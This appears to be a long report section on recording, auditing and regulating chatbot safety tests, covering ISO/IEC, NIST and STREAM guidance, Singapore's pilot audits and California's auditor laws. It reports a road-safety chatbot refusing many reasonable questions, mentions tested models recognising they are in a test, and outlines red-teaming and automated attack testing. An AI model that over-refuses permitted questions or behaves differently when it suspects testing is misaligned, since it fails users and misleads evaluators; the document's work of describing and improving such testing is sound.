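A reviewer who doubts a figure in a safety case needs to trace it back to the test conversations it came from. By then, the people who ran the test may have left and the supplier may have replaced the model, so the reviewer can rely only on what the team recorded at the time. Because most international standards on testing chatbots are still drafts, a company releasing a chatbot in December 2026 has to assemble its own record format from several documents.

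### What the record should contain

Some readers want to check a result by regrading the original conversations and recalculating the failure rate. They need the transcripts, the grader's instructions and the reasons for excluding any conversations. Others want to repeat the test with new conversations, so they need the system's configuration, the scenarios and the simulated user's instructions. The following record supports both uses.

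| Field | What to write down | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The hazard, the acceptance criterion and the date the team fixed them | Whether the team chose the limit after seeing the results |
| System | Model version and provider, instructions, memory contents, tools, filters, settings and interface | Whether customers get the system that passed |
| Scenarios | Full text, authors, sources and any later changes | Whether the tests cover the known causes of the hazard |
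| Simulated user | Model version and complete instructions | Whether the user made the test too easy |
| Length | Turns in each conversation and the rule for ending it | Whether the test reached the point where failures begin |
| Runs | Runs per scenario and every earlier attempt | Whether the team kept testing until the system passed |
| Grader | People or model version, instructions, sensitivity and specificity | How many failures the grader probably missed |
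| Exclusions | Each discarded conversation, the reason and who decided | Whether inconvenient failures disappeared |
| Results | Every failure, the rate, the upper bound and the calculation | Whether the published figure follows from the data |
| Files | All transcripts, grader outputs, tool logs and the code version | Whether the rest of the record is accurate |
| People | Who designed, ran and paid for the test | Who had an interest in the result |

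Much of this section follows advice for outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends keeping complete logs from both the tested model and the grader, because a summary figure can't show what went wrong.

The passed conversations matter as much as the failed ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the grader passed about 26 real failures. If the company had kept only the 200 conversations that the grader failed, nobody could find those 26.

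#### Three models to identify

A test with a simulated user and a model grader involves at least three models, including the one in the product. An update to any of them can change the failure rate. If the simulated user's supplier releases a more cooperative version, the assistant may seem to improve even though it has not changed.

A model's name may not be enough to identify it either. Providers can run the same model with different limits on conversation length, or store its numbers less precisely to save computing power. The International Network therefore recommends recording the provider as well as the version, and comparing early results with published scores to catch a badly configured copy.

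Repeating a test with all the same settings won't produce the same conversations. According to the guide, a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. In a long conversation, one changed word in an early reply can change what the simulated user says next and how the rest of the conversation goes. The person repeating the test should expect a similar failure rate, and needs the original confidence interval to judge whether the new rate is close enough.

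*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score has a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. If the first model scored 87 on a repeat of the test, that would be no reason to think the original result was wrong.

#### Conversation length and earlier attempts

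The record should give the length of each conversation, not just the maximum. If simulated users can leave when they are satisfied, a "50-turn test" may consist mainly of conversations that ended at turn 12, and so provide little evidence about how the system behaves at turn 50.

The International Network recommends labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. If the logs show four final tests and the safety case mentions only one, an auditor can ask about the other three. The guide also suggests numbering versions of the test. In a version such as 1.0.0, a change to the first number marks a major redesign, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. A new definition of failure would count as a major redesign, because results before and after it aren't comparable.

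Testers often adjust prompts or grading rules after looking at early results, so the guide recommends doing this on separate material. Its rule of thumb, meant as a starting point, is to use 70 to 80 percent of the test items for adjustments and keep 20 to 30 percent for the final test. Applying these percentages mechanically could cause trouble. With the invented company's 200 scenarios, they would leave 40 to 60 for the final test. At the within-scenario correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, 60 scenarios can never count as more than 300 independent conversations, and the company needs 299 for its 1 percent limit even with a perfect grader. The company would do better to write extra scenarios for adjustments and keep all 200 for the final test.

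#### Grading and signs of test recognition

For a model grader, ISED recommends disclosing the model version, the prompt, and to what extent people checked its decisions. The files should also include the grader's output. It can show, for example, that the grader missed a disclosure at turn 31, which calls for a better grader, or that a software error cut off the transcript at turn 30, which calls for repairing the test.

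If the tested model writes that it seems to be in a test, the record should include that remark. The International Network recommends reporting such remarks with the results and discussing how they might affect the results. A model that never makes such a remark may still have recognised the test.

### How incomplete published records are

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that gathers published test results and shows which details are missing. They applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting, such as the prompt format or temperature, was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the documentation the researchers looked for.

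When developers and outside testers both reported on the same model and test, the outside testers filled in 16.6 percent of the relevant fields and the developers filled in 0.0 percent. This is a little surprising, since developers have the easiest access to the settings.

Outsiders rarely get a chance to catch mistakes. For 98.2 percent of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Without the test settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from a different prompt, a different version of the model or an error.

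These figures describe what the system found in public sources, and a company may keep much better records privately. Most of the underlying tests also aren't conversations. Still, a customer with only the published results would struggle to check them.

Reuel and colleagues also trace each score through five levels, from a family of tests down to the rule for scoring one part of a test. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark refers to one category in a 500-question version of the benchmark. The invented company could do the same with a claim that its assistant is "99 percent safe", so that readers can see that the figure concerns late disclosures of suicidal thoughts in English text chats, with whole conversations as the unit.

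An evaluation card can't replace the company's own record, however, because the researchers left out decisions that publications usually don't record, such as commitments made before a test. These commitments are among the most important entries for a release decision because they show whether the company set the limit before it had the results.

### What to keep private

A complete record need not be public. ISED recommends openness by default but gives three reasons to withhold material: it may contain dangerous information, teach people to get around safeguards, or end up in the training data of later models. The invented assistant's transcripts, for example, might include a suicide method that a tested version revealed.

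ISED suggests matching the level of detail to the audience. The public might get the method, the results and a few invented examples. A trusted outside body could see more under suitable controls, while the developer needs the full details of a weakness to fix it. A company can do this without losing much credibility if it states what it withheld and who has seen the withheld material.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report and still have them reviewed. The developer shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has examined the missing material, though they still have to trust that party's judgement.

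### The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing a series of documents on testing AI. Part 2 is in force, while the parts on verification and validation, red teaming and text-based generative AI were still in preparation in mid-2026. A supplier can therefore agree in a contract to follow Part 2, but can't yet claim to meet a final version of the other three.

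#### Part 2: applying software-testing standards

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) is a technical specification that mainly explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI. It requires testers to follow the processes in Part 2 of that series and produce the documents described in Part 3, including test plans, test cases, test logs and problem reports.

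The method starts from risks like those in the hazard log, and the team chooses tests for the ones that testing can reduce. An auditor should then be able to trace a hazard in the log to the test that addresses it, or a test to the hazard that justifies it. A test with no matching hazard may be a waste of money, while a serious hazard with no test needs another safeguard or an explanation.

Part 2 also distinguishes levels of testing. A supplier does model testing when it tests its language model alone. The invented company does system testing when it runs conversations through the finished app with memory and filters on. The pharmacy chain from the earlier example does acceptance testing if it tries the product before accepting it. Labelling each result with its level would make it harder to present a model's score as evidence about a whole product.

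The specification covers all kinds of AI, from expert systems to neural networks, and none of its section headings is about conversations. A tester could produce every required document without recording how the simulated user behaved or how long the conversations were, so the company has to add those fields itself.

#### Part 3: verification and validation

Part 3 will give guidance on verification and validation using formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation and evaluation. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the needs of its intended use. The invented assistant could pass verification because it always offers human help after a disclosure, but fail validation because people in a crisis don't understand the offer or can't reach anyone.

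The first ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 went back to the committee in October 2025. A second draft reached the approval stage in February 2026, and the American standards store was still selling it as a draft in August.

#### Part 7: red teaming

ISO/IEC's plan for Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It includes choosing risks and attack methods, carrying out the work, and documenting and reporting the findings. ISO registered the project in April 2025, and Germany's standards body still listed it as a project in August 2026.

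Red teaming needs a slightly different record from a test that estimates a failure rate. Suppose that on the 30th attempt, a tester gets the assistant to ignore a disclosure. The reader needs the successful conversation, the 29 unsuccessful ones, the time spent and the tester's level of skill to judge whether an ordinary user might cause the same failure by accident.

#### Part 8: text-based generative AI

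Part 8 is the most relevant to chatbots, which ISO/IEC's proposal lists as a use case. The proposal covers red teaming, benchmarks, and how to interpret and document the results. Singapore presented the proposed standard at an international meeting it hosted in April 2026, according to SmartCitiesWorld. By June a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at an early stage.

The proposal rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. That makes sense for a standard covering everything from shopping assistants to medical chatbots, but it limits what compliance could prove. One company might test 50 conversations and another 5,000, and both could comply. A customer would still need to check the number of independent conversations and the upper bound.

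The title also limits Part 8 to systems that take in and produce text. A voice assistant can fail because it mishears a word, a risk identified in Hinata's safety case, so its developer would need further tests for speech.

### Certificates for organisations and products

Companies often advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems. To be certified, an organisation has to set policies for its AI work, assign responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, and check and improve its own processes. One of the standard's controls covers documenting how the organisation verifies and validates its systems, so an auditor can ask to see the testing procedure and evidence that staff follow it.

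A certified company decides how much risk it accepts, so it could release an assistant that mishandles one disclosure in ten if its own rules allowed that. The certificate is still useful to a customer because a company with a working management system is more likely to keep complete records and notice when a supplier changes a model. The customer should also ask for the test record.

Two further standards, both published in 2025, supplement this system. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. The assessment can reveal hazards that the development team overlooked, such as harm to a user's family, which the team can add to the hazard log. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the competence and conduct of bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. It does not cover how the AI itself behaves.

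AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to certifying a product. It covers AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with tools, and combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests that the company must repeat while the certificate is valid. The publisher regularly revises the standard, so a buyer should ask which version a certificate refers to. The buyer also needs to know which agent the testers examined and with what settings.

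### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark tests, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing goals and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March. The International Network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST's AI news list showed no final version in early December.

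The draft is voluntary and focuses on what models can do. In a comment on it, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to give reliability more weight, since accuracy alone is not enough. Reliability matters for the invented assistant because the company's 1 percent limit applies to how often it goes wrong, and a capable model may respond perfectly to a disclosure on one attempt and badly on the next.

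The International Network's guide has a similar gap. Its glossary defines multi-turn tests and gives a chatbot conversation as an example, but the guide excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the invented company's test is one of these. Much of the advice on logs and settings still applies, but the company can't claim that the guide covers its whole test.

NIST has also published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which can allow some test items to be harder than others. For a conversation test, a simple version would be

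log[*p*ₛ / (1 − *p*ₛ)] = β + *u*ₛ,

where *p*ₛ is the chance of failure in scenario *s*, β sets the overall level, and *u*ₛ shows how much harder or easier that scenario is than a typical one. The spread of the *u*ₛ values plays the same part as the within-scenario correlation did earlier, but the model estimates it as part of the analysis.

NIST applied the approach to results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods. To use it, an analyst needs the result of every run, labelled by scenario. A record that gives only "7 failures in 1,000 conversations" is not enough.

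A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2 or the TEVV-Athlon framework, may suit conversations better. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation combines several "events" that produce data about the qualities it wants to measure. The invented company could use one event for long conversations, another for memory and a third for the crisis-line filter. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

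Singapore's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* already provides guidance for complete applications. The International Network refers testers to it for help choosing measures, running repeated trials and using model graders. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Part 8 of the ISO/IEC series builds on this earlier work. A company preparing for Part 8 could therefore start with the kit, though the final standard may differ.

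### System cards and the STREAM checklist

A system card is a report a developer publishes about a model, usually at release, describing its test results, risks and safeguards. For many customers, it is the only available evidence about the model inside the product they are buying.

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a checklist for reports of AI test results, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, companies and civil society. Version 1 covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, but many of its questions would suit any test. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, the number of test items and runs, and the uncertainty in the results. It should also explain how people or models graded the answers and, if a model did, whether anyone compared its grades with human grades.

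Two of STREAM's less obvious questions would also improve a chatbot's test record. The first is how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. If the invented company's grader finished at midnight and the product came out at nine the next morning, nobody could have read many transcripts. The second is whether people disagreed about what the results meant. If a clinician considered three passed conversations dangerous, the person approving the release should know, even if the team outvoted the clinician.

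STREAM also recommends that developers report what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered it in advance. For the invented company, that result would be an upper bound of 1 percent or more. A developer that can't name such a result has probably not made a claim that its test can check.

STREAM's summary checklist has no entries for a simulated user's instructions, conversation length or discarded results. STREAM also measures how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a test that was far too easy.

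In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed and two co-authors used STREAM to compare the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report shows why the record should include changes to test material. OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. This probably improved the test, but the score is not directly comparable with results from the original version.

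Published results for conversations leave similar questions open. In Anthropic's election tests, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 percent of simulated multi-turn conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent. Anthropic published these figures with the model names, the general type of scenario and a note that the released models have further protections. A reader also needs the number of conversations to judge whether Opus is really better. Chance could easily explain a gap of four percentage points with 100 independent conversations per model, but would be very unlikely to explain it with 1,000.

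The reader would also need the grader's error rates, because most of the 6 percent of Opus's conversations recorded as failures could be false alarms. A customer can ask the developer for the missing figures, and should treat the result as weak evidence if the developer won't provide them even in confidence.

### The documents compared

The status column gives the latest status found for each document in 2026. "Guidance only" means the document is not itself a basis for a certificate.

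| Document | Status | What to record | Certificate | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Risks, test plans, cases, logs and problems | No certificate scheme of its own | No separate section |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft in August | Verification and validation work | None while in draft | Covers AI systems in general |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Project in August | Red-team methods and findings | None while in draft | Covers AI systems in general |
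| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Early draft in June | Test methods, results and their interpretation | None while in draft | Names chatbots; text only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Policies, responsibilities, risks and procedures | Yes, for an organisation | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Published 2025 | Effects on people and society | Guidance only | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published 2025 | Certifiers' competence and audit work | Sets rules for certifiers | No |
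| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft; comments closed in March | Goals, settings, analysis and results | Guidance only | Concerns automated benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | Statistical model and uncertainty | Guidance only | Tried on question benchmarks |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft; comments closed in October | Test goals, events and data | Guidance only | Adaptable to them |
| International Network's guide | Published July 2026 | Full logs, versions, settings and changes | Guidance only | Defines multi-turn tests |
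| Singapore's Starter Kit | Published | Measures, trials and grading | Guidance only | Covers applications such as chatbots |
| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | Test design, grading, results and conclusions | Reporting checklist only | No separate fields |
| Evaluation Cards | In use since 2026 | Benchmark, model, settings and source | Reporting format only | No separate fields |
| AIUC-1 | Published; regularly revised | Controls and technical test results | Yes, for AI agents | Covers agents that converse |

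## Independent audits and the rules for auditors

A complete record lets an outsider check whether a safety case matches what happened in the tests. But companies hire outsiders for several different jobs and tend to call them all audits, so a customer who receives an "audit report" should first find out what the auditor did.

### Four services sold as audits

| Service | What the outsider does | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
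|---|---|---|---|
| New tests | Runs its own conversations with the system | This version rarely failed in those conversations | Whether the developer's own results are right |
| Check of the developer's tests | Reads transcripts, regrades some and recalculates the failure rate | The reported rate follows from the tests | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Check of procedures | Compares the company's records with its own rules or the law | Staff did what the rules require | Whether the rules make the system safe |
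| Certification of a management system | Compares policies and responsibilities with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires | How any particular product behaves |

Suppose a company's test scenarios never include an indirect hint of suicidal thoughts. An auditor could confirm the failure rate, the procedures and the management system without anyone discovering that the assistant ignores such hints. New tests could reveal the problem, but an outsider who only runs new tests won't notice if the assistant failed the company's own test nine times before passing.

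Some providers therefore combine services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the publisher of the AIUC-1 standard. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants review a company's controls in areas such as security, with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests of the AI agent.

### Auditing the invented company's results

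An outside firm now audits the invented company's claim that its assistant mishandles fewer than 1 percent of disclosures. The company bases this claim on 200 scenarios, each run five times, with no recorded failures.

The auditor and the company agree on the criteria before looking at any results. These include the hazard-log entry with its 1 percent limit, the company's written testing procedure and any standard the company says it follows. The auditor can check who chose the limit, when and why, but it can't decide for the company that ten mishandled disclosures a month are acceptable.

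The company and the auditor also agree on the scope, so the company can easily get a flattering report by leaving risks out. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope. If the company left out the assistant's memory, for example, the auditor could honestly report no problems and miss every user whose warning sign appeared in an earlier chat.

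#### Access

AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot*, a case study from Singapore, distinguishes three levels of access. An auditor with white-box access can see the model's structure and weights, its instructions and its safeguards. An auditor with black-box access can see the outputs and their probabilities, and one with "no-box" access can see only the final outputs.

An auditor of test evidence also needs the logs, the grader's instructions and time with the people who ran the tests. The auditor can compare the list of test runs with the model supplier's bills to find out whether the team left out any failed attempts. If the bills show a week of heavy use with no recorded test, the team needs to explain it.

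Auditors can generally offer more assurance when they have more access. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposed four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A chatbot company that hires a firm for a few weeks gets an audit near the bottom of that range, so the auditor has to accept a good deal without verifying it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in evaluations. For example, an evaluator who needs the company's permission to report a bad result isn't meaningfully independent.

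#### Sampling, rerunning and regrading

The auditor chooses transcripts at random and has its own clinicians read them. Suppose they read 100 of the 1,000 conversations and find nothing wrong. If *K* of the 1,000 are failures that the grader missed, the chance that none of them is in the sample is roughly

(1 − 100/1,000)*ᴷ*.

This falls to about 5 percent when *K* is 28, so the unread conversations could still contain as many as 28 failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that there are fewer than ten failures, the clinicians would have to read about 260 conversations without finding any. They can also pick out the riskiest transcripts, such as those with a vague hint at turn 40, but the auditor should report those separately because they aren't a random sample.

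Rerunning some tests shows whether the recorded results came from the system the company plans to release. If the auditor runs 50 of the scenarios once each and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be 5.8 percent, so the rerun can't confirm the 1 percent limit. It can expose a large error, however, because an assistant that failed 10 percent of the time would pass all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. The auditor should also write some new scenarios, in case the team has adjusted the assistant to its own 200 scenarios.

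The clinicians also regrade a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. Since the grader passed everything, the auditor has to add conversations that contain known failures, taken from the new version if possible. If the grader catches 18 of 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 68 percent. The company's safety case allowed for 66 percent, so the claim still holds. If the grader catches only 14, its sensitivity could be as low as 46 percent, which would raise the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate to about 1.4 percent, and the assistant would not meet its criterion.

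#### The report

A new California law, AB 1405, provides a good outline for an audit report. As the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out, the auditor must give:

- the scope and objectives;
- the results, with the documents needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, as far as they fall within the scope;
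- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law.

The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. For the invented company, the limitations should include the claim's dependence on an assumed within-scenario correlation of 0.2.

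### Two chatbots in Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies that use AI with outside testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation ran the pilot with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. In both cases described here, the firms ran new tests on a finished chatbot.

#### Changi Airport's AskMax

AskMax answers travellers' questions about topics such as check-in, transit and shops. It retrieves airport information for a language model to use, and filters check both the question and the reply. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax*, two firms tested the system with different methods.

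PRISM Eval, from Paris, tried to provoke harmful replies in six areas, including hate, disinformation and illegal activities. Its software sent about 27,000 prompts, refining its attacks during the test. A model scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for full compliance with detailed harmful information. An attack counted as successful if the reply scored 3 or more.

The software reports how many steps it needs, on average, to get a bad reply. The industry has no accepted figure for how many steps a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport had to judge the results against its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with plain language models, but those models lack AskMax's filters and airport information, so a chatbot could easily beat them and still not be safe enough for the public.

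Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, looked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. It generated about 100 multi-turn conversations per topic and ran them on a copy of the live system. To find invented facts, one grader split each reply into claims and checked them against the airport's information. This method can't catch errors in that information. If the airport's records gave an outdated closing time for a shop, AskMax could repeat it and pass the check.

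Guardrails AI adjusted its three graders over three or four rounds until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport. Reviewers then checked a sample by hand. Involving the airport makes sense because its staff know best what counts as a correct answer about it, but a company also has an interest in lenient grading. An independent auditor should therefore record every adjustment and then measure the finished grader on new conversations.

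The case study describes 100 conversations per topic as "statistically robust". Whether it is depends on the claim being tested, because the failure rate could still be about 3 percent even if none of 100 independent conversations failed. The testers also changed their priorities midway, after seeing recurring patterns. Adapting the tests this way is good for finding faults but doesn't suit a pass-or-fail release test.

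The work took more effort than one might expect from the number of prompts. For PRISM Eval's part alone, the airport and the tester each spent about 50 hours, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the two systems. An upgrade to PRISM Eval's platform broke the test scripts partway through, so the team had to adjust them.

#### An insurer's road-safety chatbot

The other chatbot gives driving advice on the website of a multinational insurer. It relies on a public document of about 200 pages and answers at most ten questions in a row. The testing firm, Verify AI, had no-box access, so it did not know which model the chatbot used or what safeguards it had.

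Verify AI tested the chatbot with 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions that went beyond the chatbot's document, and 50,000 hostile prompts. It often found hallucinations (statements that no evidence supports) but struggled to explain them because it couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

The chatbot also refused many reasonable questions about safety. Verify AI found that many of the errors in the chatbot's accuracy scores were refusals. If the insurer had seen only the accuracy score, it might have spent months correcting the chatbot's facts when the filters were causing many of the errors.

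Testing from the outside took fairly little time and money. The insurer's technical staff spent about 8 hours on it and Verify AI about 38, and model fees came to less than £1,000. But Verify AI found diagnosis slow and uncertain, and called for minimum transparency standards to make such audits practical. This kind of test is probably enough for a company that only wants to know whether its chatbot fails, but to repair the chatbot, the company will need to let the tester see more of the system.

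Verify AI concluded that model graders are viable but unreliable without further safeguards. It compared its graders with people, checked the graders' verdicts statistically and preferred the most consistent graders. The comparison with people matters most, because a grader can be consistent and still miss serious failures, as the VERA-MH graders did.

Neither case study publishes its chatbot's failure rate or its graders' error rates. Readers can learn a lot from them about how to run such tests but can't conclude that either chatbot was safe enough to release.

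### California's laws on AI auditors

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI audit laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

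A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This probably includes the child safety audits under another California law, SB 1119, but not a private test of whether a chatbot gives correct train times. Customers may therefore find that some chatbot testers aren't on the registry. Registered auditors must submit their operating procedures and explain the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy. The state will publish this information, along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

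The other law, SB 813, creates a status called independent verification organisation for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law doesn't require any company to hire one, whereas Illinois has made annual audits compulsory for major frontier developers.

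Earlier drafts of SB 813 went further than the final law. Under one draft, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, a new commission would have set minimum standards and advanced safety standards for assessing AI systems. The final law calls for criteria for choosing auditors, so it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum test length for chatbots.

The early drafts would also have given companies more legal protection. In one, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under a later draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This seems right for chatbots, because an audit of English conversations with adults should carry little weight in a case about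 a 15-year-old who wrote in Polish.

#### Independence and payment

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. California allows this arrangement within limits. Under SB 813, a verification organisation may charge market rates but may not accept terms that make its pay depend on the result. AB 1405 prohibits audits by anyone whose financial or business ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It also prohibits auditors from evaluating systems they helped design or run.

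An auditor also may not assign someone to an audit if that person worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People who work on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no waiting period. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

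The rules do little to stop a company from commissioning two audits and showing customers only the better one. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. A customer can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the company to share every audit report on the product.

#### State rules and the alternatives

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objects to state-specific rules. The objection has some merit because a company that sells the same assistant throughout the US could end up paying several auditors to read the same transcripts. To limit this duplication, SB 813 requires the agency, as far as practicable, to follow existing professional standards and accept audits that companies have already had done for substantially similar requirements. How well this works depends on criteria the agency has yet to write.

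A federal law could replace the state rules with a single set. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a section on audits by independent verification organisations.

The UK has chosen a voluntary approach. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the government starts with the people who do the work, with a view to eventual professional certification. It plans to bring together experts and industry bodies to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information assurance providers need from the companies they examine. It has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Starting with people is practical because the main international standards for testing chatbots are still drafts, so accrediting firms against them would be hard. For now, British customers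 have to judge a chatbot tester's competence largely for themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies should have four layers of safeguards under the accord. These are internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

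SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

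The companies have until 31 January, a month after they hire the auditors, to put minimum standards for their controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work before there are definite standards to audit against, and a board committee could hold its first review before receiving any findings.

The accord may also be less informative for chatbot customers than they hope. Its controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. An auditor could find these controls satisfactory without reading any conversations with distressed users. The invented company might learn that its model supplier is well run, but it would still need its own evidence about disclosures of suicidal thoughts.

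#### Who is qualified to audit

Desai argues that the accord has a critical gap because it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

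Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements could bring the firm business and keep out some competitors. Still, Mascellino's account of the two-page accord mentions no such requirements either, and California's legislators evidently thought similar rules were worth writing into law.

Accreditation would solve only part of the problem. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills. Neither group is necessarily qualified to assess a whole AI system. An accredited firm might be excellent at tracing records but employ nobody who can recognise a dangerous reply to someone in crisis. The audit team for the invented assistant would need clinicians as well as people who understand model testing and audit procedure.

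#### Whether the audit examines the right things

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, is more worried about what audits examine. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

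The Center for Democracy and Technology sees benefits in outside assessment, such as fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain very hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. An audit report can therefore be useless even if the auditor is well qualified and independent.

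By CDT's reasoning, an audit of the invented assistant has to start with the ways the assistant is most likely to hurt someone. It would have to cover long conversations, memory and indirect disclosures, even if short conversations with blunt statements were cheaper to check. The company should also have to act on the auditor's findings, because a report it can ignore could reassure customers without making the assistant safer.

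## What the law requires operators to document

An auditor can examine only the records a company has kept, and lawmakers are starting to decide which records companies must keep. California has some of the most detailed rules for chatbots. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Other rules apply to health software in England, medical devices in the US and the largest AI models.

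### Which chatbots SB 1119 covers

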